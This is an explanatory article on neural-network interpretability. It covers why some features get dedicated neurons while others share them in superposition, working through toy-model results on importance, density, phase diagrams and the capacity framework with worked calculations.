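# Why some features get their own neurons in a neural network while others share them

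## What does it mean for a feature to have its own neuron?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Its basic units are neurons. Each neuron takes in many numbers and outputs one, its activation, and "fires" on an input when that activation is large. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, have long studied neurons by looking at which inputs make them fire.

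Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, and these are called monosemantic. The image classifier InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that fire on curves. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of an InceptionV1 neuron that fires on both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If every property that a network represents had its own neuron, a researcher could list the properties by listing the neurons.

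"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first is any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count just as much as "cat". The second is any property that a person would recognise, but a network may pick up on properties that nobody has a word for yet. The third is a property to which any sufficiently large network reliably gives a neuron. They lean towards the third and admit that it is slightly circular. It is more circular still when used to explain why some features get neurons, because it guarantees every feature a neuron in some large enough network. In looser and more common use, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French" or "a curve is here". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, add that a feature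 should not break down into simpler independent factors.

### Neurons inside a language model

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands. This vector is the start of the residual stream. The model then applies a stack of blocks, each with two parts. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each one adds its result, so the stream at any depth is a running sum:

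stream after the block = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting unit, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. Each hidden unit between the two matrices is a neuron, and its column in the second matrix is its output vector. The output vector stays the same on every input, and only the activation that scales it changes, which is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Leaving aside a final rescaling step, a neuron's direct effect on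 a token's logit is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with that token's row of the unembedding. So a neuron whose output vector lines up with the row for "John" makes "John" more likely whenever it fires.

In older networks the nonlinear function was usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron compares the stream with a single weight vector, and its activation is never negative. Noam Shazeer proposed a different design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), in which each activation is the product of two terms. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that use one version of it, SwiGLU, and set out the arithmetic for a single neuron. It has a gate vector and an input vector, and the layer takes the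 dot product of each with the (normalised) stream:

activation = Swish(gate match) × (input match), where Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Swish(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, with a shallow dip below zero in between. If the gate match is 4, Swish gives about 3.9, so the gate is open. An input match of 3 then gives an activation of about 11.8, and an input match of −3 gives about −11.8. If the gate match is −4, Swish gives about −0.07, and the same two input matches give activations only about 0.2 in size.

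A gated neuron can thus fire strongly in two ways, called its poles. A positive activation adds the output vector to the stream, and a negative one subtracts it. In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, the gate vector matches "a verb comes next", while the input and output vectors both lie along "the next word is *review*". When the context calls for a verb, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing leaning towards or away from *review*. Otherwise, it does very little. Neither pole is more fundamental than the other, because flipping the signs of both the input and output vectors swaps the poles without changing what the neuron adds to the stream. Some researchers therefore treat each pole as a separate unit.

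### Dedicated dimensions and dedicated neurons

At one token position, the activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a point in a space with *n* axes, one per neuron. Most work assumes that a network represents a feature as a direction in this space, and that the more strongly the feature is present, the further the point lies along that direction. A feature has a dedicated neuron when its direction runs along one axis and no other feature's direction has a component along that axis.

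A feature's direction has little reason to line up with a coordinate axis in the residual stream. If you rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in every matrix that takes the stream as input, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the coordinates are entirely different. This doesn't work in the middle of an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if you rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU, and rotate back, you get (1, −1) again. Axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with neurons but does not force them to.

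In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that let Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form ("the parents are", "the parent is") while every other unit stayed at its average value. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which carry the same contribution after the second matrix. The privileged basis probably explains this gap, and the paper proposes it as a hypothesis.

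Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "this text is French" and "this text is a recipe". If French lies along (1, 0) and recipe along (0, 1), each feature has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes French (0.71, 0.71) and recipe (−0.71, 0.71). The directions are still at right angles, so a later layer can recover either feature without interference from the other by taking a dot product with its direction. Each feature still has a dedicated dimension, meaning a direction that belongs to it alone, but neither has a dedicated neuron. The second neuron fires on both French text and recipes. The first has a positive activation on French and a negative one on recipes, and the two contributions cancel to zero on a French recipe. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would see the features mixed together, even though the layer keeps them separate.

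The rotated arrangement needs both positive and negative activations. ReLU activations are never negative, and two directions with no negative entries can be orthogonal only if they share no neurons. Gated neurons don't have this restriction. The mismatch between dimensions and neurons can also go the other way, when a feature has one neuron that no other feature uses but also relies on a second neuron that it shares.

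Superposition begins when there are more features than dimensions. If the two-neuron layer also has to represent "this text is a poem", three directions must fit into a plane, and the best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart. French text at strength 1 then produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the other two directions, an error called interference. A later ReLU can discard negative readings, so French on its own does no harm, but in a French poem the two features each reduce the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. Superposition works much better in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that ended up with both dedicated and shared neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition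 in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons.

A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition, as the turned pair shows. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds that a network may combine two correlated properties in one neuron, and that a neuron that helps multiply two numbers may respond to their sum and so fire when either is large. Bereska and Gavves mention another cause of polysemanticity, in which noise during training spreads one feature over several neurons.

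### Clean by which measure?

Researchers call a neuron clean when it seems to do one thing, but some judge this by the inputs that activate it and others by its effect on the output. For example, a neuron might fire most strongly on chess commentary and less strongly on sentences about hotel arrivals, hospital appointments and paying by post. In all of these contexts, its output vector raises the logit of the token "check".

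The quickest measure is to collect the passages on which a neuron fires hardest and see what they have in common. By this measure, the imagined neuron is purely a chess neuron. But the method can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined a neuron in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, and found that the sentences that activated it most looked like song titles. When they used sentences from Wikipedia instead, the top ones seemed to be about historical events, or perhaps just to begin with a date. Looking only at the strongest activations can also make a neuron seem more specialized than it is. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons had one main feature behind their largest activations and a mixture behind the smaller ones.

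A stricter measure counts everything that activates the neuron, even weakly. The imagined neuron fails this test because chess and hotels have little to do with each other. But the result depends on how weak an activation must be before it stops counting, and on what counts as one thing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on sea voyages in general and on steam engines. These could be three topics, or one topic and some loosely related material. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the model depends more on stronger activations, which is a reason not to give much weight to weak ones that don't quite fit the topic.

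The remaining measure is what the neuron adds to the residual stream, regardless of what makes it fire. By this measure the imagined neuron again has a single feature, but that feature is now the word "check", and chess is only one of the contexts in which it fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a real neuron like this in a Llama model. It fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards "John". It does this with a negative activation, which subtracts its output vector, and an automatic description of what makes it fire never mentioned the name. The output measure works best when the output vector corresponds to particular tokens. Earlier in the network, a neuron's effect depends mostly on how later layers use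 its output, so the output vector can need as much interpretation as the inputs did.

### Four proposed reasons

Researchers have proposed four reasons why a feature might get its own neuron, including importance and frequency. Training penalises some errors more than others, and interference with an important feature raises the loss more than freeing a neuron for other features would lower it. Frequency matters because features that share neurons interfere with each other mainly when they are active together, so a feature that is active on half of all inputs would often interfere with the features sharing its neurons.

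A feature may also get its own neuron because computing it requires a nonlinear gate. The residual stream can carry a feature past an MLP layer without using any neuron, but a feature such as "French, and also a question" must first be computed, and no weighted sum of "French" and "question" is active only when both are. The layer needs a threshold, and only its neurons supply one. The last reason is that a neuron may affect the output directly. When its output vector acts directly on the unembedding, no later layer can filter out interference, so a neuron that did two jobs would put its errors straight into the predictions.

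Researchers disagree about how many features have their own neuron. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the position that the neurons of language models are polysemantic, while Cammarata argues that most neuron poles have one main job.

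## When does a small trained model give a feature its own neuron?

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so nobody can check which ones have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the features themselves. They generated lists of random numbers, called each position in the list a feature, and trained very small networks to pass the list through a narrow layer and rebuild it. They set how often each feature was active and how much an error on it counted, so they could change one setting at a time and see how the network represented each feature.

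### A model that only stores features

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. On any given input a feature is either zero or takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Its density p is the fraction of inputs on which it is nonzero. In most of the experiments all features have the same density and are active independently of each other. The network has one weight matrix, W, and uses it twice:

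h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden layer h has only m numbers, fewer than n. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The transposed matrix Wᵀ reads each feature back by taking the dot product of h with that same direction. The bias b adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU. Training minimises a weighted squared error:

loss = average over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

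The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance. A feature with importance 10 adds ten times as much to the loss as a feature with importance 1 and the same error.

After training, the length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network stores feature i and close to 0 if it ignores it. A stored feature has a dedicated dimension if no other feature's direction overlaps with Wᵢ, and otherwise it shares dimensions with other features. The model applies no nonlinear function to h, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis and we can't yet learn anything about neurons from these experiments.

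### Why a linear model gains nothing by sharing

Without the ReLU at the output, the model is linear, and Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result about linear networks to write its loss as two sums:

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features at full length, a gain called feature benefit. The second sum, interference, grows whenever two features' directions overlap.

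In a linear model with two features and one hidden dimension, each feature's direction is a single number. With W = [1, 0], the model stores feature 1 perfectly and the loss is I₂. With W = [1, −1], it stores both at full length, but they interfere with each other and the loss is I₁ + I₂. Shrinking both numbers reduces the interference but gives up some of the benefit of storing the features. If both importances are 1, the lowest loss from shrinking is exactly 1, at W = [0.71, −0.71], the same as from dropping a feature. If the importances differ, dropping the less important feature gives a strictly lower loss. Larger linear models with m hidden dimensions likewise keep the m most important features, at every density, and ignore the rest.

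A post by Linda on the forum LessWrong examines a related case where the readout is a separate matrix and all features count equally. With three features, two dimensions and exactly one feature active at a time, the best shared arrangement puts the directions 120 degrees apart. The output is then 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the other two, for a total squared error of 1/3. Dropping one feature gives an error of 1 on a third of the inputs, so the average error is also 1/3. In her training runs, squared error gave directions that varied with no clear pattern, while an error raised to the fourth power gave regular ones. So with a linear readout, squared error does not favor spreading features out.

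The ReLU at the output breaks this tie because it sets negative readings to zero, so negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive readings. Interference then matters mostly when several features are active at once, which becomes rare as density falls.

The effect appears in a model with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. At density 1, the model gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and leaves out the other three, as a linear model would. At density 0.2, it stores the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and leaves out the fifth. At density 0.1, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a model with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start sharing dimensions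 first as density falls, and the most important ones last.

### Two features in one dimension

With the ReLU, we can calculate by hand when sharing is worthwhile. We leave out the biases and compare three ways of storing two features of equal density in one dimension.

The first two candidates, W = [1, 0] and W = [0, 1], each keep one feature and drop the other. The model outputs zero for a dropped feature, so the error equals the feature's value. Each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, and its value when active is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the average of x² equal to 1/3. Dropping feature 2 therefore adds I₂p/3 to the loss.

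The third, W = [1, −1], stores both in opposite directions, so the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the network reads both correctly. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the hidden number is 0.5, and the readings are 0.5 and 0. Both are off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such random values is 1/6, and both features are active on p² of inputs, so the cost is:

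cost of opposite directions = p²(I₁ + I₂)/6

This is below the cost of dropping the less important feature when

p < 2·min(I₁, I₂)/(I₁ + I₂)

If the features are equally important, sharing a neuron gives a lower loss than dropping one feature at every density below 1. With importances 1 and 10, sharing is better only below a density of 2/11, or about 0.18. At density 0.1, dropping the lesser feature gives a loss of 0.033 and sharing gives 0.018. At density 0.5, dropping it gives 0.17 and sharing gives 0.46, because the lesser feature interferes with the important one on half of the inputs where the important one is active.

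Elhage and colleagues hold the importance of feature 1 at 1 and vary that of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10. The formula then gives these boundaries:

| Density of both features | Feature 2 ignored | Both stored in opposite directions | Feature 2 has the dimension to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | importance below 0.82 | 0.82 to 1.22 | above 1.22 |
| 0.5 | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 3 | above 3 |
| 0.2 | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 9 | above 9 |
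| 0.1 | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 19 | above 19 |

Below a density of 0.18, every importance they tested falls in the shared region. They trained ten networks at each combination of density and importance, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. Their map, which they call a phase diagram after the maps of ice, water and steam in physics, has the same three regions as the calculated one.

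The changes are abrupt because each candidate has its own loss curve, and as importance or density varies, the candidate with the lowest loss changes where two curves cross. At one such crossing, the length of feature 2's direction jumps from 0 to 1. At the other boundary, it stays at 1 and the network drops feature 1. So in this model, a feature gets a dedicated dimension only when the other feature isn't represented.

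An important feature can get its own dimension when there are other features that can share instead. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compare four options: drop the third feature, drop one of the others, pair the third with one of the others, or pair the other two and leave the third alone. When the third feature has importance 3, the other two have importance 1, and the density is 0.1, dropping one of the less important features gives a loss of 0.033. Pairing the important feature with another gives 0.0067, and pairing the two less important features gives 0.0033. This last option has the lowest loss of the four at every density below 1, and it gives the important feature its own dimension. With one dimension and only one less important feature, the important feature would have shared at this density. The comparison leaves out a fifth option, in which all three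 features overlap.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers only three settings of W, and there is a better one at high density. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, worked out the full loss for two equally important features in a model without biases. Two kinds of solution are local minima. In one, the directions are opposite, as above, but their length rises from 1 at very low density to 1.22 at density 1, which makes up for some of the cancellation. In the other, both features point the same way, with W = [0.71, 0.71], so both readings are the average of x₁ and x₂ and neither feature has a dedicated dimension. This second solution has the lower loss when the density is above about 0.58, where opposite directions are still the best of the formula's three settings. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found it independently and called it the "confused feature" regime in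 a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*.

The missing biases help explain this. At equal importance, pointing both features the same way gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, exactly the same as keeping one feature and using a bias to output the average value of the other. A network without biases cannot output that constant, so the sum of the two features serves as a rough substitute.

The networks behind the trained phase diagram do have biases, so dropping a feature adds less loss than the formula assumes. The reduction is 7.5 per cent at density 0.1 and 75 per cent at density 1. If the loss from using opposite directions is unchanged, the density at which the switch happens falls from 1 to 0.57 for two equally important features, but only from 0.18 to 0.16 for importances 1 and 10. The formula is a decent guide when one feature matters much more than the other, and a poor one when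 both matter equally and are often active. McGrath also found that the best weights can shift smoothly as density changes, which he used to explain a blurry patch in the trained diagram near the point where the three regions meet.

The threshold also depends on the values that active features take. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same two-feature case with features that are either 0 or 1. When both are active, the hidden number is 1 − 1 = 0, so the network recovers neither. Sharing therefore beats dropping one feature only below a density of 1/2, instead of 1. With importances 1 and 10, the same change would halve the threshold from 0.18 to 0.09. All else equal, features that are either off or at full strength are thus more likely to get their own dimension than features that often fire weakly.

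The formula also assumes that the features are independent. Sharing a dimension adds error only on inputs where both features are active, so the result depends on how often one is active when the other is. For independent features, this fraction equals the density p. If two features never occur together, sharing one dimension adds no error. If they always occur together, the formula predicts that they should never share, unless they are equally important, in which case it gives a tie. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training models with two pairs of features and two dimensions. When the members of a pair always occurred together, the model put them at right angles, and when they never did, it put them in opposite directions. In a larger model with ten dimensions and 20 features in two sets of ten, the features within each set ended up nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between sets.

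Pairs of features that always occur together can also merge. If the model can store only one of the two, it stores their sum and ignores their difference, because the sum affects the loss more than either feature alone. A researcher would then find one direction that responds to both features, but the network doesn't represent them separately.

### Sudden for a feature, gradual for a layer

Features can share dimensions in several ways. When Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, each with its own dimensions at right angles to those of the other groups. Two features could share one dimension as an opposite pair, three could share two dimensions as a triangle, four could share three as a tetrahedron, and five could share two as a pentagon. The number of dimensions per feature therefore clustered at fractions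 such as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 2/5. Opposite pairs were the most stable and persisted over a wide range of densities. Elhage and colleagues described the geometry as seeming "too elegant to be true" and suspected that at least some of it was peculiar to their model.

Jumps also occur during training. In one run, some features moved suddenly from one fraction to another and swapped places, and the loss dropped a little each time. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a closed formula for the model's loss and analyses training as a series of moves between distinct arrangements, many of them regular polygons. It applies a theory that scores each arrangement by its loss and a measure of its complexity. The theory correctly predicted which arrangements appeared and when one replaced another.

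Large models change more smoothly with width. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were active on each input, and varied the width of the hidden layer. In narrow models, some features had directions of appreciable length and the others had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the fraction of stored features rose continuously until the model stored every feature.

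Wider models stored more features until every feature had a direction. The width at which this happened grew roughly in proportion to the number of active features times the logarithm of the ratio of total to active features. Beyond that width, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the width. The number of stored features always exceeded the number of dimensions, so the network never stored just a smaller set of features with one dimension each. This fits the two-feature rule that equally important features share a dimension at low densities.

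So a single feature can switch abruptly between being ignored and being stored, while the fraction of stored features in the whole layer changes gradually. This is a reason for caution in interpreting the phase diagrams. Shi and colleagues add that a diagram of trained networks shows the arrangement training reached, which may not be the one with the lowest possible loss.

### Adding neurons

All of these models lack a privileged basis. To get neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer too:

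h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Now W connects features to individual neurons, and anyone can read off which neuron serves which feature. They used ten features, five neurons and importances that fell by a quarter from each feature to the next (0.75ⁱ for feature i), which made the most important feature about 13 times as important as the least. At each density they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss. They reported these arrangements:

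| Density | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons hold | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | nothing left over | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 10 features in 5 neurons | 10 |

As density falls, features lose their dedicated neurons one or two at a time. At densities between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features have their own neurons, the next three share two neurons, and the network ignores the remaining four. Two features still have their own neurons at a density of 0.15, and one does at 0.12. These are presumably the most important features, since those are also the last to lose their own neurons in the storage model. At a density of 0.08 or below, even the most important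 feature has no neuron of its own.

With a hidden ReLU, an opposite pair no longer fits in one neuron. A neuron with weights [1, −1] outputs zero whenever only feature 2 is active, so the network loses that feature. The simplest arrangement in these results stores three features in two neurons. One feature activates both neurons, another only the first, and the third only the second. Each neuron responds to two features, but when only one feature is active, the pair of activations still shows which one it is. A gated neuron could in principle hold an opposite pair, with positive activations for one feature and negative activations for the other.

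At lower densities, the codes become more complex. At 0.12, one of the four shared neurons separates more important features from less important ones. Three more important features each use a different pair of the other three neurons, and three less important features each use one of them alone. At 0.04 and below, every feature uses a different pair of the five neurons, which have exactly ten possible pairs.

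As density falls in this model, fewer features have their own neurons, and the most important ones keep theirs longest. At a density of 0.5 or above, the fifth most important feature has its own neuron, though it is less than a third as important as the top one. At a density of 0.08, even the top feature shares a neuron.

### How far the results carry

Elhage and colleagues point out a serious weakness in the model with neurons. Its task is to copy its input, which doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. The ReLU makes copying harder, and training finds ways to avoid its effect. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, which pushes the neurons into the range where ReLU passes its input through unchanged. If there are no biases but many features, the average effect of all the features pushes the neurons into the same range. This was one reason for keeping the model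 as small as five neurons. Neurons in real networks are there to compute something, so Elhage and colleagues next studied a model that calculates absolute values, which it can't do without the hidden ReLU.

The arrangements in the table are also the best of 1,000 attempts. According to the paper, typical solutions were often similar, but models of this size were hard to train. A large language model gets one training run, so its neurons may be further from the best arrangement than those in the table.

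Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the experiments before publication, confirming the basic findings about storage. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, some of which seemed to produce more polysemantic neurons than others. The exact densities in the tables aren't predictions about a language model, which has different activation functions, trains on a different loss and contains features whose densities and importances nobody has measured.

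The authors expected the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less confident about the geometry. They wrote that it was unclear how much of the structure they found in the small copying model's neurons would generalise.

Real language models provide some quantitative evidence about how features are stored, though not about neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues, who argued that when a toy model stores all its features in overlapping directions, its loss should fall in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, Liu and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the toy model predicts 1. They treated tokens as the features and examined how the rows of the unembedding overlap. Shi and colleagues accept this as support for a particular reading of the unembedding, but say it doesn't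 establish why loss falls with width in the rest of the network. The unembedding reads from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so even a perfect match there would not show how often features share neurons in the MLP layers.

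## How much more important must a feature be?

In the small networks above, the most important features kept their own dimensions longest as density fell, but how much more important they had to be varied greatly with the density and the numbers of features and dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats a layer as having a fixed number of dimensions, which training divides among its features to lower the loss as much as possible. This gives a general rule for which features share and, in one simple model, an exact ratio.

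### The budget

The share of a dimension that a feature receives is its capacity. For feature i with direction Wᵢ, it is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself, so the denominator is never smaller than the numerator and capacity never exceeds 1. It equals 1 only when Wᵢ is at right angles to every other feature's direction. A feature that the network does not represent has capacity 0 by convention.

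Two features stored in opposite directions at equal length have a capacity of 1/2 each. If the second is only half as long as the first, the capacities become 0.8 and 0.2, so a network can split a dimension unevenly by adjusting lengths. Three features stored at equal length, 120 degrees apart in a plane, have a capacity of 2/3 each. Features in the storage experiments clustered at 1/2 and 2/3, and Shi and colleagues show that the measure used there is equivalent to the capacity formula.

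In each of these examples the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, D. They can add up to less, as when two features in a plane point the same way, but never to more. We can see why by listing the dot products of Wᵢ with all n feature directions and scaling the list to length 1. Cᵢ is then the square of the list's i-th entry. The n lists all lie in a subspace with at most D dimensions, because the feature directions have only D coordinates. For any unit-length list in that subspace, the square of the i-th entry is at most the squared length of the i-th axis's projection onto the subspace. Those squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities add up to at most D.

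Scherlis and colleagues also prove that, for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to D, some W produces them.

### Why sharing features have equal returns

Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss. The best arrangement then uses all the available capacity, so the problem is how to divide it among the features. A feature's marginal return is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gains capacity. If one feature has a marginal return of 5 and another has one of 3, moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second to the first lowers the loss by about 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02. Such moves stop lowering the loss only when the two returns are equal.

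They can also stop because a feature has reached a limit. A feature at capacity 1 can't take any more, even if its return is still higher than the others'. A feature at capacity 0 has nothing to give up. So at the best division there is a common value r such that

- if 0 < Cᵢ < 1, the marginal return of feature i equals r;
- if Cᵢ = 1, its return is at least r;
- if Cᵢ = 0, its return is at most r.

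Features therefore don't need equal importance to share. They need equal returns at the capacities they end up with.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how a feature's return changes as it gains capacity. Suppose two features have fractional capacity and equal returns. If returns increase with capacity, moving a little capacity from one to the other raises the receiver's return and lowers the giver's, so the next transfer is even more beneficial. This continues until one of the features reaches 0 or 1. Repeating this with other pairs leaves at most one feature with fractional capacity. Since the total capacity D is a whole number and every other feature has 0 or 1, that feature must also have 0 or 1, so no features share.

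If two features have equal marginal returns and those returns diminish, moving capacity from one to the other lowers the marginal return of the feature that gains it and raises that of the feature that loses it. It is then better to move the capacity back, so both features can stay at fractional capacities.

### A model with an exact answer

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues needed a network whose loss they could write in terms of capacities. The storage model was unsuitable, and it also does no computing, so they chose a small calculation instead. The target is a single number, a weighted sum of squares:

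y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

The coefficient vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has D neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network's output is the sum of these squares plus a bias. Training minimises the squared error. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so they take both negative and positive values.

When two features of importance 1 share one neuron, the weights [1, −1] give (x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. The first two terms are the target, and the third is interference, which is zero whenever either feature is zero.

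The size of the interference relative to the cost of dropping a feature depends on the feature's kurtosis, k. This is the average of x⁴ for a feature scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and it is large when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. The expected loss is

loss = (k − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error on the terms that belong in the target, and the second is the error from the products that don't. High kurtosis makes the first sum count for more, and so makes interference a relatively cheap price for storing extra features. Rewriting the dot products as capacities and giving each direction its best length turns the loss into a sum with one term per feature:

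loss from feature i = 2(k − 1)vᵢ²(1 − Cᵢ) / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

Its slope gives the marginal return:

return of feature i = 2 × [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

Capacity appears only in the denominator of the return, multiplied by k − 3. If k is above 3, the return falls as capacity rises, and features can share dimensions. If k is below 3, the return rises with capacity, and each feature gets a whole dimension or none. If k is exactly 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, the return is constant.

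Suppose a feature is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where it is uniform between −1 and 1. Its variance is p/3 and its average fourth power is p/5, so its kurtosis k is (p/5)/(p/3)² = 1.8/p, which is above 3 when the density p is below 0.6. If the feature is always active, k is 1.8. With importance 1, its loss is then 0.8 at capacity 0, 0.57 at capacity 1/2 and 0 at capacity 1, so the second half of the dimension reduces the loss more than twice as much as the first. If two such features have one dimension between them, the total loss is lower when one takes all of it (0.8) than when they split it equally (1.14). At a density of 0.1, k is 18 and the three losses are 17, 1.8 and 0. The first half of the dimension then gives nearly all of the reduction, and the total loss for two features is 3.6 if they split the dimension and 17 if one takes all of it.

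Density affects sharing here only through kurtosis, which also depends on the values a feature takes when active. If those values are always +1 or −1, the kurtosis k is 1/p, where p is the density, and sharing begins only when p is below 1/3. If they follow a normal distribution, k is 3/p and sharing can begin at any density below 1. Shi and colleagues caution that the threshold of 3 applies only to this particular loss and is not a general test for sparse features.

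The rule of equal returns now gives the best capacities. The expression in square brackets must have the same value, λ, for every feature that shares. Solving for capacity gives

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

for k above 3. Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1, and λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to D.

### Six features, three neurons

Scherlis and colleagues draw their main diagram for six features and three neurons, with one feature of importance V and five of importance 1. When V is also 1 and k is above 3, every feature gets half a dimension.

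At a density of 0.1 and V = 1.5, the formula gives the important feature a capacity of 0.74 and the others 0.45 each. All their marginal returns are about 7.5, as the rule requires. At V = 3, the important feature has a whole dimension and the other five split the remaining two, at 0.4 each. Its return is still 18, while theirs is 9, so it would get more capacity if one dimension were not the maximum. At V = 0.1, the return on this feature's first bit of capacity is only 1.4, compared with 4.8 for the others at 0.6 each, so the network gives that feature no capacity.

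The two boundaries follow from comparing returns at the limits. The feature keeps a whole dimension when V is at least 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4), and the network ignores it when V is at most 10/(3k + 1). For features that are uniform when active, this gives:

| Density | Kurtosis | Ignored | Shares | Has its own dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | V below 1 | never | V above 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | below 0.85 | 0.85 to 1.16 | above 1.16 |
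| 0.1 | 18 | below 0.18 | 0.18 to 2.13 | above 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | below 0.02 | 0.02 to 2.46 | above 2.46 |

At a density of 0.5, a feature 16 per cent more important than the rest already has a dimension to itself. Making the features rarer raises the importance required, but never beyond 2.5 times that of the rest. For very rare features, the formula makes capacity almost proportional to importance, so the important feature's share of the three dimensions is 3V/(V + 5), which reaches one full dimension at V = 2.5. The lower boundary, below which a feature is dropped, keeps falling towards zero. In this model, then, sparsity mainly keeps unimportant features from being dropped, and disadvantages the important ones much less.

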